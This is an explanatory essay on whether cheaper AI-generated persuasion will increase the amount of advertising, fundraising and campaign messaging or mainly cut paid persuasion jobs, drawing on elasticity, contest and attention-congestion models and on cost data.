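# Does cheaper AI persuasion mean more persuasion, or only fewer people paid to do it?

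## What is persuasion labor, and how can the volume of influence be measured?

Persuasion is using a message to try to change what someone else believes or does. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, excludes payment and force, so a discount is not persuasion but the advertisement announcing it is. Companies persuade people to buy, charities persuade them to give, and campaigns persuade them to vote. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work, such as writing copy, designing flyers and knocking on doors. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the copy and hold the conversation for a small fraction of the cost. That could mean the same amount of persuasion with fewer people paid to do it, or it could mean much more persuasion. Whether more persuasion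 would change more minds is a separate question.

Fundraising email shows the difference. A former staffer at Democratic Party headquarters, writing for the Center for Digital Action, recalls having four drafts ready in 2012 for the Supreme Court's ruling on the Affordable Care Act, a long one and a short one for each outcome. Each draft took somebody's time. A campaign that once paid a writer for three versions of an appeal could now get three hundred from a language model in an afternoon, and some firms already do something close to this. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, reports that Push Digital Group, which works for Republicans, uses AI to produce hundreds of ad variants automatically. During the 2024 race, a Biden campaign official told Fortune (2024) that some of the campaign's AI-generated fundraising emails had done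 better than the human ones. The time saved was smaller than a jump from three drafts to three hundred suggests. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group, said AI cut its drafting time for 2024 solicitations by one third, presumably because people still had to choose and edit what the model produced.

### Which jobs count

Persuasion labor is paid human work meant to change what others believe, buy, give or vote for. Copywriters, public relations specialists, fundraisers, paid canvassers and the people who write a campaign's speeches and texts all do it. The work also includes conversation, some of which AI now handles. Days before the 2026 midterm elections, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covered campaigns whose AI agents text back and forth with voters, sometimes in thousands of conversations a day. One of these campaigns was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in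 heavily Republican West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" and found the choice probably the most complicated of the race. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells a similar service, offers campaigns "a trained AI employee."

How much of the economy goes into changing minds? The best-known answer is a quarter. Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer, both economists, published it in 1995 under the title *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion*. They went down the US Census Bureau's list of occupations, guessed what share of working time people in each one spend persuading, multiplied that share by the number of workers, and added up the results. The weights and totals for 1993 look like this:

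| Guessed share of time | Occupations | Full-time equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Lawyers and judges; public relations specialists; actors and directors; social, recreational and religious workers | 2.2 |
| 75% | Managers; salespeople other than cashiers; teachers and professors; supervisors; editors and reporters; counselors | 26.0 |
| 50% | Police; claims adjusters; health professionals; authors; social scientists; teachers' aides | 3.0 |
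| 25% | Natural scientists; legal assistants | 0.2 |

That makes 31.3 million persuaders out of 119.3 million workers, or 26 percent. Gerry Antioch, writing at the Australian Treasury, calls the figure a "guesstimate" in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* and points out that the 75 percent row largely determines it. Managers account for 11.5 million of the total, and giving them a weight of zero lowers the share to below 17 percent. Public relations specialists, whose work is about as purely persuasion as any on the list, number 160,000, or one worker in 750.

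Antioch repeated the exercise with the same weights and got 29 percent for 2003 and 30 percent for 2009. Some of the rise from 1993 to 2003 is relabeling, because the Census Bureau had redrawn its categories. The 1993 list had 100,000 actors and directors, while Antioch's list for 2003 has 2.1 million artists, musicians, singers, producers and directors, all at full weight. Without that row in either year, the increase shrinks from nearly three points to about one and a half. Antioch warns that 1993 and 2003 make a poor comparison.

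These figures are also shares of employment, and converting them to shares of GDP requires another guess. Antioch multiplied the 30 percent by labor's share of national income, roughly 60 percent, to get 18 percent. He then assumed that a fifth to a quarter of capital income also comes from persuasion, which adds 8 to 10 percentage points. In his view, brand names and other assets that the national accounts may record poorly bring the total close to 30 percent.

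McCloskey (2007), in *How to Buy, Sell, Make, Manage, Produce, Transact, Consume with Words*, repeated the count for 2005 and again got about a quarter, but with lower weights for police, health workers and educators. The old weights would have given 28.4 percent. When she instead guessed how much of each industry's output consists of persuasion, she got only about 17 percent. She said she meant to raise the question, not settle it, and suggested that researchers replace the guesses by interviewing workers or riding along in squad cars.

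The count is too broad for some purposes because McCloskey's definition of persuasion, which she also calls "sweet talk", includes a foreman coaxing a crew and a nurse talking a patient into finishing the pills, though nobody hires a nurse mainly to change minds. Her definition is also narrower than DellaVigna and Gentzkow's in one respect, because it excludes plain information. Definitions this loose allow almost any total. McCloskey and the Association of National Advertisers, for example, cannot be measuring the same thing. She regards advertising as a tiny part of persuasion, while the association, which has reasons to prefer a large number, credited advertising alone with 19 percent of GDP in 2014, according to a blog post by Joyful Public Speaking, *Public speaking only was the 7th most common fear of Americans* (2019).

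If persuasion labor means jobs whose purpose is to persuade, it excludes most managers, teachers and nurses but includes copywriters, publicists, fundraisers and canvassers. Salespeople, who vastly outnumber copywriters, are harder to classify. Their job is to get people to buy, but they spend much of the working day on stock, demonstrations and payment.

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) uses computer science to explain why persuasion has needed so many skilled people. A persuader has a stock of facts and wants the selection that will raise a listener's belief in some claim above a threshold. Each added fact can change what the others seem to show, so the persuader cannot judge them one at a time. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially with the number of facts, and twenty facts allow about a million selections. The listener only has to check the selection offered,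 which is quick. If that is right, a good part of a copywriter's fee pays for search, and three hundred cheap drafts can provide that search as long as somebody then finds out which draft works. Wojtowicz adds that many cases are far easier than the worst one, since cherry-picking examples often takes no skill.

### From messages made to minds changed

A persuasion attempt is one message or conversation delivered to one person and intended to change a belief or an action. For it to succeed, someone must make the message, someone must deliver it, and the recipient must notice it and then think or do something they would not have otherwise. Total influence is the sum of those changes across everyone, which differs from the number of attempts.

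Spending accompanies this chain and has two parts, production cost and delivery cost. Production cost is the cost of making the message, including writing, design, filming, or a persuader's time in a conversation. Delivery cost is the cost of putting it in front of someone, such as airtime, ad placement, carrier fees and postage. AI directly affects production cost but not delivery prices such as postage.

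A hypothetical campaign has 100,000 supporters on its email list. Every week it pays a writer $900 for three appeals and sends them to the whole list, at ten cents per thousand emails. Then it switches to a language model that costs $20 a week. It can still send three appeals a week but split them into three hundred versions, each going to a thousand people, or it can send thirty appeals a week.

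| Per week | Human writer | AI, same mail | AI, ten times the mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions made | 3 | 300 | 300 |
| Emails delivered | 300,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Emails read | 60,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Gifts that would not have come otherwise | 120 | 120 | 125 |
| Spending | $930 | $50 | $320 |

With ten times the mail, supporters who used to read one email in five now read one in forty, and most of the extra reading comes from people who had already decided whether to give. So versions rise a hundredfold, deliveries tenfold, and gifts by 4 percent, while spending falls by two thirds. Anyone tracking only one row would be misled about the others. The numbers could also come out differently. If testing three hundred versions turned up a much better appeal, gifts might double without any extra email.

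Voters' inboxes are crowded. A Minnesota voter might hear from campaigns in Texas, California or Florida, as MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) notes. But attention may not be the main limit on persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay from before the current generation of chatbots, argues that personal time limits persuasion more, because brief contact with a stranger seldom changes anyone's politics, whereas a friend or spouse has years to work on it. That would make AI conversation a bigger change than AI email, since campaign staff run out of time for conversation.

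DellaVigna and Gentzkow have a measure that keeps these links apart, the persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who received the message and were not already doing what it asked:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

In this formula, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted without a message. In their example, mailers urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the treatment group received a mailer and 80 percent would have voted regardless, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. The mailer persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted, but the campaign reached very few such people. Cheaper delivery would therefore help that campaign far more than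 better writing.

### Displacement, expansion, or both

Displacement means AI takes over work people used to be paid for, while the number of persuasion attempts stays about the same. The middle column of the table shows pure displacement. Expansion means the number of attempts grows because each one costs less. How much it grows depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

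AI can increase persuasion and reduce paid work at the same time. Suppose it cuts the human time behind each message by 90 percent and the campaign sends five times as many messages. Attempts rise fivefold while paid hours fall by half. Hours would hold steady only if attempts rose tenfold. Schneier on Security describes both effects. It says campaigners see AI as a way to "augment or even replace expensive humans", and that state representatives and school board members may soon send the flood of texts that voters now associate with the tightest national races. Parsi's chatbots look more like expansion, since the appeal of AI texting is that it reaches voters whom staff and volunteers could not.

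Rivalry makes influence harder to measure by counting messages. *Persuasion as a Contest*, by Skaperdas and Vaidya, treats advertising, campaigning and litigation as contests in which each side's chance of convincing the audience depends on what every side spends. If that chance depends on a side's share of the total effort, two rivals who both send ten times as many messages have the same chances as before. McCloskey argued in 2007 that if one salesman gets a computer-assisted video, the other will need one too, and she concluded that persuasion would never become cheap the way cotton cloth had. AI has since made a single message cheap, but her point about rivals may well hold.

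### What to count at each link

Evidence on how many messages are made comes from archives of ads and press releases, and from software that estimates how much of their text came from AI. Occupational surveys and payroll records show how many people still make them. Advertising revenue and campaign finance filings cover spending, though they often combine production and delivery. Evidence on delivery comes from ad impressions, airtime logs, and counts of emails and texts sent. Delivery is incomplete even in careful studies. In a Yahoo advertising experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, only 64 percent of the users assigned to see a retailer's ads were shown any.

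Open rates, viewing time and recall surveys give a rough idea of what people notice, though people don't always read the emails they open. Measuring whether a message changed minds requires a comparison with people who did not get it. Experimenters usually report an effect in percentage points, meaning the average shift on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, or in the share of people who act, compared with a control group. It matters which of the two they measured. Asking people their opinion minutes after a conversation is quick. Checking public turnout records after an election, as many of the voter mobilization experiments in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey did, takes longer but does not rely on people's accounts of their own behavior.

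## What does economics predict when a persuasive message gets cheaper to make?

Cheaper messages could leave persuaders with more paid work or less, depending on how far the price of a message falls and how strongly buyers respond. The hopeful case is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox can help an occupation only if customers respond strongly to lower prices and the technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

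### When cheaper messages mean more work

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) uses cloth to show when higher productivity increases employment. If better looms let each weaver produce 1 percent more, a yard needs about 1 percent less labor. If wages are the only cost and the mills compete, the price also falls by 1 percent. Buyers then buy e percent more cloth, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by e − 1 percent, so it grows if e is above one and shrinks if e is below one.

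A persuasion attempt has costs besides labor, such as airtime and postage, so its price falls by less. Let s be labor's share of the cost of an attempt. If human time per attempt falls by 1 percent, the cost falls by s percent, the number of attempts rises by e × s percent, and total paid hours change by:

e × s − 1 percent

Hours of work rise only if the elasticity of demand multiplied by labor's share of the cost exceeds 1. With an elasticity of 1.2, labor has to make up more than 83 percent of the cost. With an elasticity of 1 or less, hours don't rise, whatever labor's share.

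Two hypothetical channels both have an elasticity of 1.2. In one, which resembles television, production is 10 percent of the cost, and AI cuts that production cost by 90 percent. In the other, which resembles one-to-one conversation, the persuader's time is 95 percent of the cost, and AI cuts the cost of that time by 99 percent. The cost shares are invented, and real budgets may differ.

| After AI (before = 100) | Television-like | Conversation-like |
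|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 91 | 6 |
| Number of attempts | 112 | 2,955 |
| Total spending | 102 | 176 |
| Paid hours of the labor AI replaces | 11 | 30 |

In the television case, the price drops by only 9 percent because airtime costs the same as before. Volume rises by 12 percent, but each ad needs a tenth of the former work, so 89 percent of production labor disappears. Saving those jobs would require a demand elasticity of about 24, which is implausibly high. In the conversation case, volume rises thirtyfold, but paid hours still fall by 70 percent.

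The test applies only to small changes, so the second result doesn't contradict it, even though 1.2 × 0.95 is 1.14, which passes. As AI takes over more of the conversation, labor's share of the remaining cost shrinks, and eventually e times s drops below 1. In this example, paid hours grow until AI has removed about 74 percent of the human time per conversation, when they are 12 percent above where they began. They return to their starting level when AI has removed 91 percent, and fall quickly after that.

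The same channel can gain jobs when AI assists workers and lose them when AI replaces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gain from AI at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. If persuaders got 30 percent more done per hour, hours worked would rise by 3 or 4 percent in the conversation channel and fall by about a fifth in television production. The early gain for canvassers might not last, because AI could later replace them.

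How much labor AI removes is partly an economic choice. Economists measure how easily technology replaces labor with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of technology to labor when their relative price changes by 1 percent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* uses a σ of 5 as an example of easy substitution. In the standard two-input model, cheaper AI raises the demand for labor only if the elasticity of demand, e, is larger than σ. If e is 1.2, cheaper AI lowers the demand for labor in a job with a σ of 5 and raises it in a job with a σ of 0.5.

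*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) assumes that, within the same industry, AI easily replaces people in producing low-quality content but complements them in producing high-quality content, where somebody has to verify the facts. Cheaper AI therefore cuts the cost of low-quality content more than that of high-quality content, and the supply of low-quality content rises. The paper presents no evidence that its assumption will remain true as models get better at verifying facts.

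### Why demand cannot stay that elastic

The thirtyfold increase in conversations assumes that the elasticity is still 1.2 after the price has fallen by 94 percent, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Under that assumption, a campaign that used to hold 20,000 conversations with voters would now hold nearly 600,000, more than the number of people who vote in a typical US House race.

Bessen explains why demand tends to run out. People have many possible uses for a product, and each use is worth a different amount to them. When cloth is expensive, they buy a set of clothes and nothing else. As it gets cheaper they buy spare clothes and then curtains, and eventually there is little left that they want cloth for. While most uses are still too expensive, a price cut brings in many of them and demand is elastic. Once people have covered most uses, a further cut adds very little. His estimates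 for three American industries show how large the change can be:

| Product | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. After demand was satisfied, further gains in output per worker cut jobs. The number of production workers in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade.

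Bessen proves that elasticity falls below one at low prices for several common distributions of value, including the exponential. If the value of conversations to a campaign follows an exponential distribution and the elasticity is 1.2 at the old price, the 94 percent price cut only triples the number of conversations. Even if conversations were free, their number would rise no more than 3.3-fold. Under these assumptions, paid hours fall by 97 percent instead of 70. The television case hardly changes, because a 9 percent price cut is too small for the shape of the demand curve to matter.

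On that curve, paid hours survive only if the elasticity at the old price was at least about 4.9. Cotton and steel started below that and cars started above it. Demand for campaign conversations may resemble demand for cars in 1910, since campaigns have never been able to afford more than a small fraction of the conversations they would like. But a campaign also needs voters who are willing to talk, while a car buyer can use the car without anyone else's cooperation.

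The approach also assumes that buyers get the savings. If a texting company uses AI but keeps its old prices, buyers have no reason to order more messages, and paid hours fall by the full amount of time saved. Testing the condition requires the labor share, price, and volume from the same channel. If paid hours rose after a price cut in a channel where labor was a tenth of the cost, and nothing else had changed, the condition would be wrong. Rising hours in a growing economy would not be enough to disprove it, because demand for advertising also grows with incomes.

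### What happens when rivals respond

A campaign buys ads largely because its opponent does, but a demand curve treats each buyer separately. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of this kind of rivalry in 1980. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the work that followed, opens with two parties that buy advertising to win an office.

Each of n rivals values the prize at V and pays c for every message. A rival's chance of winning is its share of all the messages sent. If it sends g messages and everyone together sends G, its expected gain is:

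V × g / G − c × g

An extra message raises the rival's chance of winning by (G − g) / G². The rival keeps buying until that gain, multiplied by V, equals the cost c. With equal rivals, G is n × g, and solving for g gives:

g = V × (n − 1) / (n² × c)

Multiplying this by the cost c and the number of rivals n gives total spending. The c cancels, leaving V × (n − 1) / n.

In Tullock's model, the price of a message has no effect on how much the rivals spend. If two parties each value a seat at $10 million, each spends $2.5 million. When a conversation with a voter costs a dollar, each side holds 2.5 million of them. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, each side holds 25 million, and both still have an even chance of winning. The model also allows for diminishing returns, so that doubling a side's messages less than doubles their weight. That lowers total spending, but the price of a message still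 doesn't affect it.

In the contest model, the elasticity is exactly one. Since labor is never the entire cost, e times s is below 1, and every improvement reduces paid hours. For conversations, the model predicts about 17 times as many conversations and 83 percent fewer paid hours. For television, it predicts 10 percent more ads, and the money that used to pay film crews and editors goes to the stations.

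The outcome depends heavily on whether both parties face the same costs. If only one party has the tool and pays ten cents for what costs its opponent a dollar, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 91 percent. Both parties also spend less, about $830,000 each instead of $2.5 million, because the disadvantaged side has little reason to keep paying for a race it will probably lose and the other side can win with less money. This is the only version of the contest where cheap persuasion clearly changes who wins, and the advantage lasts only until the opponent buys the same software.

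Corchón covers a different case, a head start, in which one party would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both made the same effort. With equal costs, each side spends $900,000 on the $10 million seat and the odds stay at 90 to 10. Again, the price of a message changes neither figure. The model therefore predicts little spending in safe seats even when messages are almost free, though the parties would still send more messages there as the price fell.

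The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A seat in Congress is worth the same however many ads the candidates run, but two soft drink companies that advertise heavily may get people to drink more soda. In Corchón's general model, effort can add to the prize. Suppose each message adds five cents to a $10 million prize. At a dollar per message the two rivals together spend $5.3 million, and at ten cents they spend $10 million. Spending rises because each ten-cent message adds half its cost to the prize, whoever wins.

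Some persuaders have no rival of comparable size. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who pay to shift public opinion so that majorities support what the elites want. In the model, a divided public suits an elite because a small push can later change which side has the majority. When AI lowers the cost of shifting opinion, a single elite moves the public toward that division faster. With no opponent's messages to offset the elite's, a lower price changes opinion as well as the number of messages.

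A test of the basic contest model would compare races with similar stakes and the same number of serious candidates before and after messages got cheaper. If the model is right, spending should stay level while the number of messages rises. If spending rose too, the first assumption to doubt would be that the prize is fixed. The equal-odds result also fails if messages from opposing sides don't cancel out, and only experiments and election results can show whether they do.

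### Who else joins in

The contest so far has a fixed number of rivals. In practice, taking part has a cost of its own, since a candidate needs a consultant and some kind of staff before sending the first message. Call that fixed cost F. Each rival in the contest expects to win V / n and spends V × (n − 1) / n², which leaves V / n². New rivals keep entering as long as that remainder covers F, so the number who enter is about:

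n = √(V / F)

If the prize is $10 million and taking part costs a fixed $100,000, ten rivals enter. If AI replaces a consultant and cuts that fixed cost to $1,000, a hundred enter. Total spending on messages rises only from $9 million to $9.9 million, so each rival spends about $99,000 instead of $900,000.

For a television ad or a mass email, most production cost behaves like F. Filming an ad costs the same whether ten thousand people see it or ten million, so cheaper filming gives an advertiser no reason to buy more airtime for an ad it was already running. It does give people who couldn't afford to film an ad a reason to start advertising. Each additional conversation, however, used to take up more of somebody's time, so AI lowers c there. The two models together predict that AI copywriting will mostly bring in new senders, such as school board candidates and small shops, while AI conversation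 will mostly let existing campaigns hold far more conversations. If the extra ads came mainly from the companies that already advertised most, this account of production cost would be wrong.

*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that visible spending on a contest leaves out a good deal of what rivals spend, because they also pay to enter. With four rivals, visible spending comes to 75 percent of the prize, but the total including entry costs is at least 91 percent. As entry costs approach zero, rivals together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth.

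Tullock doubted that conclusion because people in real contests seem to spend far less than the prize is worth. Cornes and Hartley tried the usual explanations: there are few rivals, extra effort has diminishing returns, and some rivals are stronger than others. They found that all three stop mattering once entry is cheap enough. The gap remains unexplained, which is a reason to trust the direction of the model's predictions more than its dollar figures. The square-root rule is easier to check. If the cost of running a campaign falls sharply and the number of candidates or advertisers barely changes, something else was limiting entry, perhaps the rules for getting on the ballot or the need for a product to sell.

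### Competing for the same attention

Both the demand curve and the contest leave out the recipient's limited time. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) argues that as messages get cheaper to create and send, the recipient becomes the main bottleneck. Senders, unlike recipients, know what is in their messages. When sending is expensive, senders do the screening, because they won't pay to send something unlikely to interest anyone. When it is cheap, the recipient has to do the screening instead.

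*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003) models a household's mail. Each sender can send one letter, and senders differ in how much they would earn if the household read it. The household can't tell the letters apart without opening them, so it opens some at random. A sender mails its letter if those earnings, multiplied by the chance that the letter is opened, cover the cost of sending it.

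Suppose there are 1,000 possible senders whose earnings from a read letter run evenly from one dollar down to nothing, and the household opens 200 letters. Then the cost of sending falls from 30 cents to 5:

| | 30 cents a letter | 5 cents a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 400 | 800 |
| Letters opened | 200 | 200 |
| Average earnings per opened letter | 80 cents | 60 cents |
| Total earnings from opened letters | $160 | $120 |

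The volume of mail doubles, but its effect, measured by what it earns, falls by a quarter. The 400 new senders have less to offer, and each of their letters that gets opened displaces a better one. Senders still make more after postage, $80 instead of $40. But if the extra 25 cents had been a tax, the senders and the treasury together would have had $140. That is why Anderson and de Palma favor a small tax on messages when recipients are overloaded.

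In the model, recipients also choose how many letters to open. If the weakest senders also offer readers the least, cheap mail lowers the average value of a letter, people open fewer, and the loss is larger than in the table. Some people refuse messages altogether, for example by joining the US Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketers. In the model, too many people sign up because they ignore what the callers lose.

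Congestion existed well before AI. Anderson and de Palma report that Americans threw out 46 percent of bulk mail unopened, and that in a 2000 telephone survey fewer than 15 percent of viewers could name an ad from the last commercial break. Their model makes strict assumptions. It treats products as unrelated, so an airline's letter competes with a bank's for attention but not for the sale. It also has people open letters at random, when in reality they recognize senders and use spam filters. Anderson and de Palma find that their main results hold when recipients do some sorting first.

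Real senders rarely stop at one message. *Shouting to be heard in advertising* (Anderson and de Palma, 2010) models firms that each decide how many messages to send, knowing that the recipient will read a fixed number and that being read twice is no better than once. Suppose one message in ten gets read and each costs a dollar to send. A firm that would earn $20 from being read sends seven, one that would earn $12 sends two, and one that would earn less than $10 sends none. Every extra message makes the other firms' messages less likely to be read, so they send more as well. With the same costs and the same attention from recipients, a market can settle into many firms sending a few messages each or fewer firms sending many each, and every active firm earns less in the second case. Raising the cost of sending can leave all of them better off, even if the extra money they pay isn't returned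 to them.

The entry model predicts more rivals when joining gets cheaper, whereas shouting can push the weaker senders out. Counting senders separately from messages would show which account is more accurate in a given channel.

Ad volume may also have a limit. In another model in Anderson and de Palma's *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (2012), total ad volume approaches a ceiling as more industries become profitable enough to advertise. If response rates per message held steady while the number of messages multiplied, that would be evidence against the attention models. A falling response rate would be weaker evidence for them than it seems, because it could also mean that AI messages are worse.

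### Finding the right message

All of these models assume a persuader can buy a message at a known price. Wojtowicz describes persuasion as a search for messages that are hard to find but easy to accept, which offers a reason why that price was high. It also explains why public information can persuade people, since the combination of facts may not have been obvious to a listener who had access to them all.

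A search like this is called NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method, including AI, can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. The printed proof has a gap, because it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The conclusion is still plausible, since many similar selection problems are known to be hard.

If the search is that hard, cheaper computing helps less than one would expect. Each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections, so ten more facts multiply it by about a thousand. When computing costs fall a thousandfold, a persuader who checks every selection can therefore handle only about ten more facts, which is a small gain for a lawyer with a large file of evidence.

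Most persuasion is probably easier than that. Finding the best delivery route is also NP-hard, but companies plan routes every day because a good route is nearly as useful as the best one. An appeal for a food bank has few facts to arrange, and an experienced writer, or a model trained on millions of appeals, can roughly predict which arrangements will work. So Wojtowicz's result suggests that AI will take over short, familiar appeals before litigation or complicated policy arguments, but it doesn't show when either will happen.

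In the model, the persuader knows how a listener's beliefs will respond to any set of facts, so checking a candidate message is quick. Real persuaders don't know that and have to test messages on people, which takes an audience, delivery costs and a way to measure the response. A sender who splits a mailing list among three hundred drafts may have too few people per draft to tell which one works best. Test subjects then become the scarce input, and large senders have far more of them than small ones. This works against the entry of new persuaders that cheaper production would otherwise bring.

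A rival with the same software can search the same public facts for arguments that support the opposite conclusion. Better search would then work much like cheaper messages in Tullock's contest, with both sides finding stronger arguments and neither gaining. This assumes that search does find more persuasive messages. If the best of three hundred tested drafts persuaded people no better than the first, then copywriters were never paid much for search, and Wojtowicz's explanation of their cost would be wrong for that kind of work.

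## How much of the cost of persuasion does AI remove?

AI can lower the cost of a persuasion attempt only by taking over work that people are paid to do. That work makes up nearly all of the cost in email but only a small part in network television, where most of the money goes to airtime.

### Television and online ads

Advertisers divide their budgets into "working" spending, which buys media such as airtime, and "non-working" spending, which is everything else. According to Adweek's *Rethinking Working and Non-Working Spend*, the World Federation of Advertisers found an average split of 70 to 30 in 2021. R3, a consultancy, attributes half of the 30 percent to agency fees and half to production. If AI made production free and agency fees stayed the same, an ad campaign would cost 15 percent less.

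These ratios are rough. In *The Myth of The Working vs. Non-Working Ratio*, the 4A's, an association of ad agencies, objects that companies often quote the ratio without defining it. For example, TrinityP3's *Working vs Non-Working Marketing Spend in the AI Era* notes that an agency's fee for planning and buying media could count as either working or non-working spend. For television alone, Simulmedia's *How Creative Drives and Impacts TV Ad Production Costs* recommends spending 20 percent on production. C&I Studios, a production company, finds that broadcast airtime often costs at least ten times as much as producing the ad, which would put production at 9 percent or less of the total.

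Much of the variation comes from how often an ad runs. A national 30-second commercial costs about $300,000 to make, according to O'Reilly's *Developing a Media Plan*, and each airing on network television costs $100,000 to $500,000. If the commercial airs twenty times at $350,000, production is 4 percent of the total. *How Much Does a 30 Second Commercial Cost* (Pirone, 2026) lists local airings from $100 and says most companies that sell to other businesses spend $5,000 to $50,000 on production. A firm that pays $5,000 for its ad and airs it twenty times at $100 spends 71 percent of its money on production. Pirone's price range for production now starts at zero, for people who make the ad themselves with AI tools. Free production would save the national advertiser very little, but it would cut the local firm's bill by more than two thirds.

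Political campaigns pay media consultants to make their ads and buy the airtime. Martin and Peskowitz (2017), in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, compared what congressional candidates paid these firms from 2010 to 2014 with the estimated cost of the broadcast airtime. Candidates paid $1.41 to $1.44 for each dollar of airtime, so about 30 percent of the money went to staff, overhead, production and profit. Political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections, paid $2.51 to $2.69, so the share was above 60 percent.

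AI could do some of the work behind that markup, but much of it seems to reflect bargaining power. Candidates paid lower markups in later campaigns than in their first, and Republicans paid about 30 cents more per dollar of airtime than Democrats. Martin and Peskowitz see no reason for a PAC's ads to cost much more to make than a candidate's. Their airtime data leave out cable, so some of the apparent markup may be cable airtime. In a survey they cite, 54 percent of consultants said they often charged a percentage of what the client spent. Cheaper filming would not reduce a commission on airtime.

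Mark Meckler, a conservative organizer, expects AI to reduce those commissions too. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, he says the usual placement fee is 15 percent and predicts that campaigns will use AI to place their own ads. He doesn't say how many have done so.

Online ads also go through middlemen, since advertisers buy much of their space in automated auctions. The Association of National Advertisers' (ANA) *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency* tracked $123 million of that spending, which bought 35.5 billion ad impressions at about $3.50 per thousand. Only 36 cents of each dollar paid for ads that effectively reached a consumer. Fees to the auction companies took 29 cents, and the other 35 went to ads people couldn't see, fake traffic and low-quality sites. By the third quarter of 2025, the share reaching consumers had risen to 47.1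 percent, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*. These are all delivery costs, which better or cheaper ad copy doesn't reduce.

### Email, texts, press releases and conversations

The table compares four other channels using invented prices. A writer earns $50 an hour and spends six hours on an email or a press release and two on a text. A canvasser earns $20 an hour and has five four-minute conversations each hour.

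| Channel | Production | Delivery | Production share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email to 100,000 people | $300 | $10 | 97% |
| One text to 100,000 phones, at 3 cents each | $100 | $3,000 | 3% |
| One press release on a paid newswire | $300 | $800 | 27% |
| 1,000 doorstep conversations | $1,333 | $2,667 | 33% |

At these prices, paid hours would rise as AI makes the work faster only if the elasticity of demand were at least slightly above 1 for email and above 30 for mass texting. A press release sent straight to reporters' inboxes costs almost nothing to deliver, so its threshold is about the same as email's.

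Almost all the cost of canvassing is labor, but canvassers spend forty minutes of each hour walking, knocking and waiting at doors where nobody answers. Phone calls have the same problem, with dialing in place of walking. A chatbot can take over the talking, but a person or a machine still has to find someone willing to talk.

Two-way texting avoids much of this, because the voter has already replied. Ten messages back and forth cost 30 cents in carrier fees at the table's price. Five minutes of staff time to handle them adds $1.67, most of which AI can remove.

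### How much time AI saves

In the best experiment on making ads, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 Americans recruited online worked with either another person or an AI agent. They had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit copy, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an ad. People working with the agent submitted about 5.8 ads each, compared with about 3.8 for those working with another person, which is about 50 percent more ads per worker, or a third less human time per ad.

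A pair of people still made more ads per session than one person with the agent, about 7.7 against 5.8, and Ju and Aral describe the AI as a partial substitute for a second person. They had no group of people working alone without the agent, so they can't measure how much it added. Independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' ads were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, the two groups' ads performed about equally well overall. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the time savings and the weakness with images may be out of date.

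The time saved in the same experiment was worth about 80 cents per ad, before the cost of running the agent, which the platform prompted every ten seconds. Participants earned $9 for a session of about 46 minutes, or roughly $2.35 per ad in the human pairs and $1.55 with the agent. By comparison, a single click on one of the ads cost $7.53 on average. Professional designers charge far more than these online participants earned, but their clients usually show each ad to far more people.

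Tests on writing find savings of a similar size. Ju and Aral cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which AI reduced the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Tech for Campaigns calculated the one-third saving it reported for 2024 by comparing AI-assisted drafts with human-only drafts across several campaigns and states. Open, click and donation rates stayed high, according to its *2024 Initial Impact Report*. If drafting is half the work behind an email, cutting drafting time by a third reduces total hours by about 17 percent.

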